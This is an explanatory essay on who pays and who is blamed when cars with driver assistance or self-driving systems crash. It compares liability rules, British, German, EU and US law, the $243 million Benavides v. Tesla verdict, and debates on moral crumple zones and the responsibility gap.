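| Strict manufacturer liability: the manufacturer pays for every crash its cars cause | Little incentive beyond her own safety | Strong incentive | Nearly always receives money, even if careless |
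| Comparative negligence: those at fault share the loss | Some incentive, depending on her share | Some incentive, depending on its share | Receives less if partly at fault |
| No-fault insurance: each person's own insurer pays | Little incentive unless her premium reflects how she drives | Little incentive unless insurers can recover money from it | Receives money quickly, usually up to a limit |

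Negligence law probably doesn't have much effect on drivers, according to an article from the Cato Institute. Few of them know the law or how much texting raises their risk. Car insurers know both, and some now adjust premiums to how a customer brakes, turns and speeds. But car insurance covers only part of the cost of crashes. Much of the rest falls on health and disability insurers, who don't charge careless drivers more.

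Courts also find it hard to judge whether a manufacturer took enough care. If they rely on industry custom, a company can escape liability by being no worse than its competitors. In 2024 that would have been a low standard for driver monitoring, since none of the 14 systems IIHS rated monitored drivers well.

### Why splitting the cost is not enough

In the earlier invented example of a driver using automation, attention costs her $2 a trip and cuts expected crash losses from $5 to 50 cents. Suppose the manufacturer could also fit a sensor that costs 30 cents a trip and prevents another 40 cents of losses, but buyers don't know about it and won't pay extra.

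Both precautions are worth taking. But the driver pays attention only if she bears more than 44 per cent of the losses, and the manufacturer fits the sensor only if it bears more than 75 per cent, so no fixed split of the losses will get them both to take precautions.

| Who pays for crashes | Driver attends? | Sensor fitted? | Total cost per trip, including precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer pays everything | No | Yes | $4.90 |
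| Driver pays everything | Yes | No | $2.50 |
| Each pays half | Yes | No | $2.50 |
| Driver pays if she looked away, otherwise the manufacturer pays | Yes | Yes | $2.40 |

The rule in the last row resembles what *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) calls manufacturer residual liability. It applies to machines that a human still partly controls. A negligent operator pays for the harm, and a negligent victim bears her own loss. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, even if the machine had no defect. If both were negligent, either or both may bear the loss, depending on which form of negligence law the country uses.

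In their model, this rule leads all three parties to take the right amount of care. It works even when buyers can't tell which machine is safer, because a dangerous one costs its manufacturer more in liability and so sells for more. The rule does not by itself discourage people from using the machines too much. A manufacturer could correct this by charging operators for each mile, but it has no similar way to charge a pedestrian who often walks near traffic.

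The rule's weakness is that the manufacturer pays nothing when the operator was negligent. That does no harm in the model, where the threat of liability makes operators careful, but many real drivers look away anyway. If the driver in the example looks away, she is liable for the full $5 of expected losses, and the manufacturer has no reason to fit even a cheap sensor.

A carmaker might then gain more from a camera that records a driver's lapses than from one that prevents them. Guerra and colleagues see an advantage in manufacturers collecting evidence of operators' negligence. For driver assistance, it would be better to also treat the manufacturer as negligent if its design predictably leads drivers to stop paying attention. Under comparative negligence, the driver and the manufacturer would then each pay part of the damages.

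The Cato Institute's article proposes a simpler rule, under which carmakers would pay the economic losses from every crash involving their cars, including cars driven by humans, and victims would not have to prove a defect. This would weaken drivers' incentive to be careful, but carmakers would have reason to work with insurers to charge careless drivers more. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* also argues for a new system and compares it to workers' compensation, which replaced most lawsuits over injuries at work.

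### Shavell's proposal to pay the state

If every car drives itself, the driver's attention no longer matters, but people still choose which car to buy and how far to travel. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) argues that ordinary liability rules would not lead people to make both choices well.

In his model, two automated cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs $50,000 in all. Without liability, each owner bears her own $25,000 loss. If the owners are strictly liable to each other, each still bears $25,000, because she receives $25,000 from the other owner and pays the same amount. If the manufacturers are strictly liable for harm to the other car, they recover the money from their customers through a fee per mile. Each owner is compensated for her own loss but still pays $25,000 per crash through the fee.

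Suppose a crash costs the two car owners $50,000 in total, and each bears half. A safer car costs $1,000 more and prevents an expected 0.025 crashes. It is worth buying because it saves the owners $1,250 together, but it saves the buyer only $625, so she chooses the cheaper car. She also travels too much. Another 1,000 miles would cause an expected 0.015 crashes, which would cost the owners $750 together, but she considers only her $375 share.

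Shavell would have each owner or manufacturer pay the state for the harm its car does to the other side. Nobody receives compensation, so each owner bears her own $25,000 loss and also pays, directly or through the fee, for the other owner's $25,000 loss. Each therefore bears the full $50,000 cost of the crash, and together they bear twice that. Shavell argues that each owner has to face the whole cost of her own choice because the owners are strangers who choose their cars separately.

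Victims would have to rely on their own insurance, and a pedestrian might have none. Guerra and colleagues also object that victims would have no reason to sue if the state kept the money. Both owners would save money by hiding a crash, though the cars' records could make that difficult. Di and colleagues call the proposal "somewhat unrealistic".

Shavell's claim that strict manufacturer liability would change nothing also depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is. In his model, buyers who must bear their own losses demand a fairly safe car even if the manufacturer is not liable. They don't demand one if advertising misleads them about safety. Strict liability would then make cars safer, because the manufacturer would pay for crashes it could have prevented.

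### Britain's immunity for the user

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats blame separately from compensation. Under the Act, a "user-in-charge" is a person who sits in an automated car and could take over the driving. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, the user-in-charge can claim immunity from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives while an authorised automated feature is on. The company that obtained the authorisation, often the manufacturer, is primarily responsible instead.

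She still has duties unrelated to steering, such as insuring the car, and she can lose the immunity if she ignores a request to take over. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold or falsify safety information, as Cruise did in the United States.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays anyone injured, including the user, without their having to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

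These laws do not protect anyone yet because there are no authorised cars. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, noted in June that the government had not listed any vehicle under the 2018 Act. A consultation on the wider rules for automated cars closed in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*. Net Zero Compare reports that the government plans to fully implement the 2024 Act in 2027.

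The draft safety principles do not cover the moment when the car hands control back to the user. The Department for Transport has left that to other rules, which will largely determine how much the immunity protects her. If she has only a few seconds to respond, she may become responsible just as the system gets into trouble, but allowing too long gives her less reason to stop what she is doing.

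### Germany and the new European directive

Germany's Ethics Commission said in its tenth rule that responsibility shifts from the motorist to the makers and operators of the technology, and to the public bodies that make decisions about it. German liability law still starts with the car's keeper, usually its owner. She is strictly liable for injuries the car causes, and her compulsory insurance pays. If an automated driving system causes the crash, the liability limit for deaths and injuries is 10 million euros, twice the usual amount.

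The driver is also liable unless she can show that she was not at fault. Since 2017 she has been allowed to turn her attention away from the road while a Level 3 system drives, but she has to take over when it signals her to or when it should be obvious to her that the system can't handle the situation. Lawyers could dispute what should be obvious to a driver who is watching a film. For cars without a driver, the 2021 law requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the system off remotely.

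These rules get money to victims fairly quickly, but the keeper cannot improve the car's software. The manufacturer has a reason to improve it only if insurers can recover their payments from the manufacturer. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive should make recovery easier. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older cars stay under rules from 1985.

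The directive explicitly covers software, including AI. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by an over-the-air update, or for failing to provide a security update the car needs. Injured people have to prove that the car was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, but they don't have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Keeping crash data secret would therefore weaken a company's position.

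Even so, this is less than full strict liability. If a car that is much safer than a human driver hits someone in a situation no car could have handled, it may not be defective. The level of safety people are entitled to expect will depend partly on whether courts compare the car with an average driver, a careful one or the best competing system.

### American law

Federal law sets safety standards for cars but mostly leaves liability for crashes to the states. A carmaker that meets those standards can still face a lawsuit. If a car crashes while driver assistance is on, victims can sue the driver, and also the carmaker over a defective design or inadequate warnings.

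Some states have special rules for automated driving systems. In Florida, the system counts as the car's operator under most traffic laws while it is on. This protects passengers from speeding tickets, but the system can't pay a fine. In July 2026, California police gained the power to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

About a dozen states have no-fault insurance, which usually covers limited amounts and still allows lawsuits over serious injuries. The most important American case on driver assistance so far arose in Florida, one of these states.

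### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on an Electrek article.

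McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. Tesla argued that he was therefore solely to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had led him to trust Autopilot too much and had let it run on a road it was not designed for.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

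The split fits the evidence on how drivers behave. McGee chose to look away at high speed with his foot on the accelerator, and he would deserve much of the blame in any car. But Tesla's design and advertising could have made him more willing to take his eyes off the road. If the jury had been able to hold only one of them responsible, it would have had to ignore one of these causes.

Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that punitive damages are economically justified when a company usually escapes paying for the harm it does, and that total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. By that formula, $243 million would be the right total for $43 million of harm if Tesla had to pay in about 18 per cent of such cases. Nobody knows the real percentage, and juries do not calculate damages this way.

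The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July 2026 to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $129 million, which would reduce Tesla's total to about $172 million. Counting all of the victims' losses would raise the limit to $387 million, and the punitive damages would stand.

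Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the $243 million crash verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation (Kang 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both views have some support. Zarra's draft paper *The cost of AI-driven accidents* cites research by Galasso and Luo in which greater liability discouraged technologies riskier than existing ones but encouraged safer ones. The effect on driver assistance would depend on whether it is riskier or safer than existing technology, and studies of insurance claims and crashes have found little added safety from it.

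In September the victims' side told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). It maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car was not defective.

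Florida's legislature could also change the rules for later cases. A 2026 bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. It stalled in committee in March, but its sponsor can introduce it again. A lobbying firm that represents Tesla in Florida has recently been working on this issue. A company that persuades lawmakers to limit its liability has less reason to take care.

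### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system often protects the system and the company behind it in a similar way, by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over.

Elish's research included the history of aircraft automation. As Zarra explains, software gradually took over more of the flying, but people kept blaming the pilot after accidents. In Tempe, Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking and was relying on the operator to intervene, yet prosecutors charged only her.

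The metaphor is not an excuse for every human near a machine. The Uber operator could have put her phone away, and McGee could have left his on the floor. It fits better when a driver is watching the road and the car suddenly swerves into oncoming traffic, leaving her no time to correct it. It also fits a Level 3 user who puts down her book as soon as the car signals her to take over but still can't work out what is happening before the crash.

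Partial automation can produce many cases in between. Zarra argues that it demands more precautions from both the manufacturer and the driver, which gives the driver more chances to neglect one. If the law requires constant attention and people can't provide it, a manufacturer will nearly always be able to show that the driver was negligent.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias warned in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally blame people only for what they could control and foresee. A machine that learns may do something that neither its user nor its engineers could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame them. Blaming the machine makes no sense, since it can't feel guilt or suffer punishment.

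Critics reply that engineers don't need to foresee the exact mistake to be responsible for it. A company that puts learning software on the road knows the software will sometimes behave unexpectedly, and is responsible for how well it prepares for that. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that automated cars act under the direction of people who set their goals, watch how they perform and update them, so we should look for responsibility among those people. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are adequate for such technology.

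These replies work well for most known failures. Someone at Cruise decided what to tell regulators, and someone at Uber decided to disable the emergency braking. They work less well when hundreds of people each made a small, reasonable decision that contributed to a crash. We may then be able to criticise the company without finding any individual who deserves much blame. If the company was careful too, there may be no one to blame, just as when a well-maintained tyre bursts, but the company can still owe the victim money.

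In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. According to Zarra, opponents say this would create moral hazard. A car would have only the money its manufacturer or owner gave it, so they could limit their losses by giving it very little.

Bonnefon and colleagues, the European Commission's expert group, warn against impunity, where a company avoids all responsibility because its software was too complicated to explain, and scapegoating, where it picks out a junior engineer or a test driver to satisfy the public. To avoid both, investigators should ask what each person knew and could have changed, beginning with those who had the most control. The group treats compensation separately, so a victim need not wait until someone decides who is to blame.

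### When a hacker causes the crash

The hacker is most to blame for a crash she causes, and she would normally be guilty of a serious crime. But the police may never find her, and she probably couldn't pay many victims. The manufacturer is also to blame if it left open a flaw it knew about or should have found, such as a default password on a server, but a passenger asleep in the back is not to blame.

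Under the new European directive, a security flaw can make a car defective, and the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation even when a hacker exploits the flaw. The company can then try to recover the money from the hacker. This gives the company a much better reason to repair flaws than a rule that let it avoid liability by blaming the hacker. But if someone hides an obstacle by aiming a laser at the car's lidar, a court would first have to decide whether people are entitled to expect a car to resist such an attack.

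Older rules fit hacking less well. In Germany, someone who uses a car without the keeper's consent is generally liable instead of the keeper, unless the keeper's carelessness made that use possible. If a hacker counts as such a user, the victim might have to turn to a compensation fund. Britain's 2018 Act applies when a car is driving itself and no individual is controlling it, so an insurer could argue that it doesn't apply when a hacker is steering. Lawmakers in both countries should settle these questions before self-driving cars are common.

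Owners can also contribute to a hack by failing to install updates. Under the British Act, an insurer can refuse to pay for an owner's own injuries if the crash happened because she failed to install an update she knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. The insurer still has to pay other victims, but it can recover some of that money from her. This penalty is sensible if installing the update takes one tap on a screen, but harsh if she has to wait weeks for a dealer's appointment.

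In the United States, a victim would usually have to prove that the car was defective or the manufacturer negligent, and the manufacturer could argue that it did not have to anticipate the crime. Suing before anyone gets hurt is difficult. After researchers hacked the Jeep in 2015, some owners sued, claiming they had overpaid for vulnerable cars. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2022 because they had not produced enough evidence of that loss.

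None of these rules would be enough after an attack on a whole fleet, because the manufacturer could go bankrupt before it paid every victim. Governments could require carmakers to pay into a common fund before they put connected fleets on the road. If contributions rose with the number of cars a single flaw could affect, a company could pay less by dividing its fleet among separate systems.
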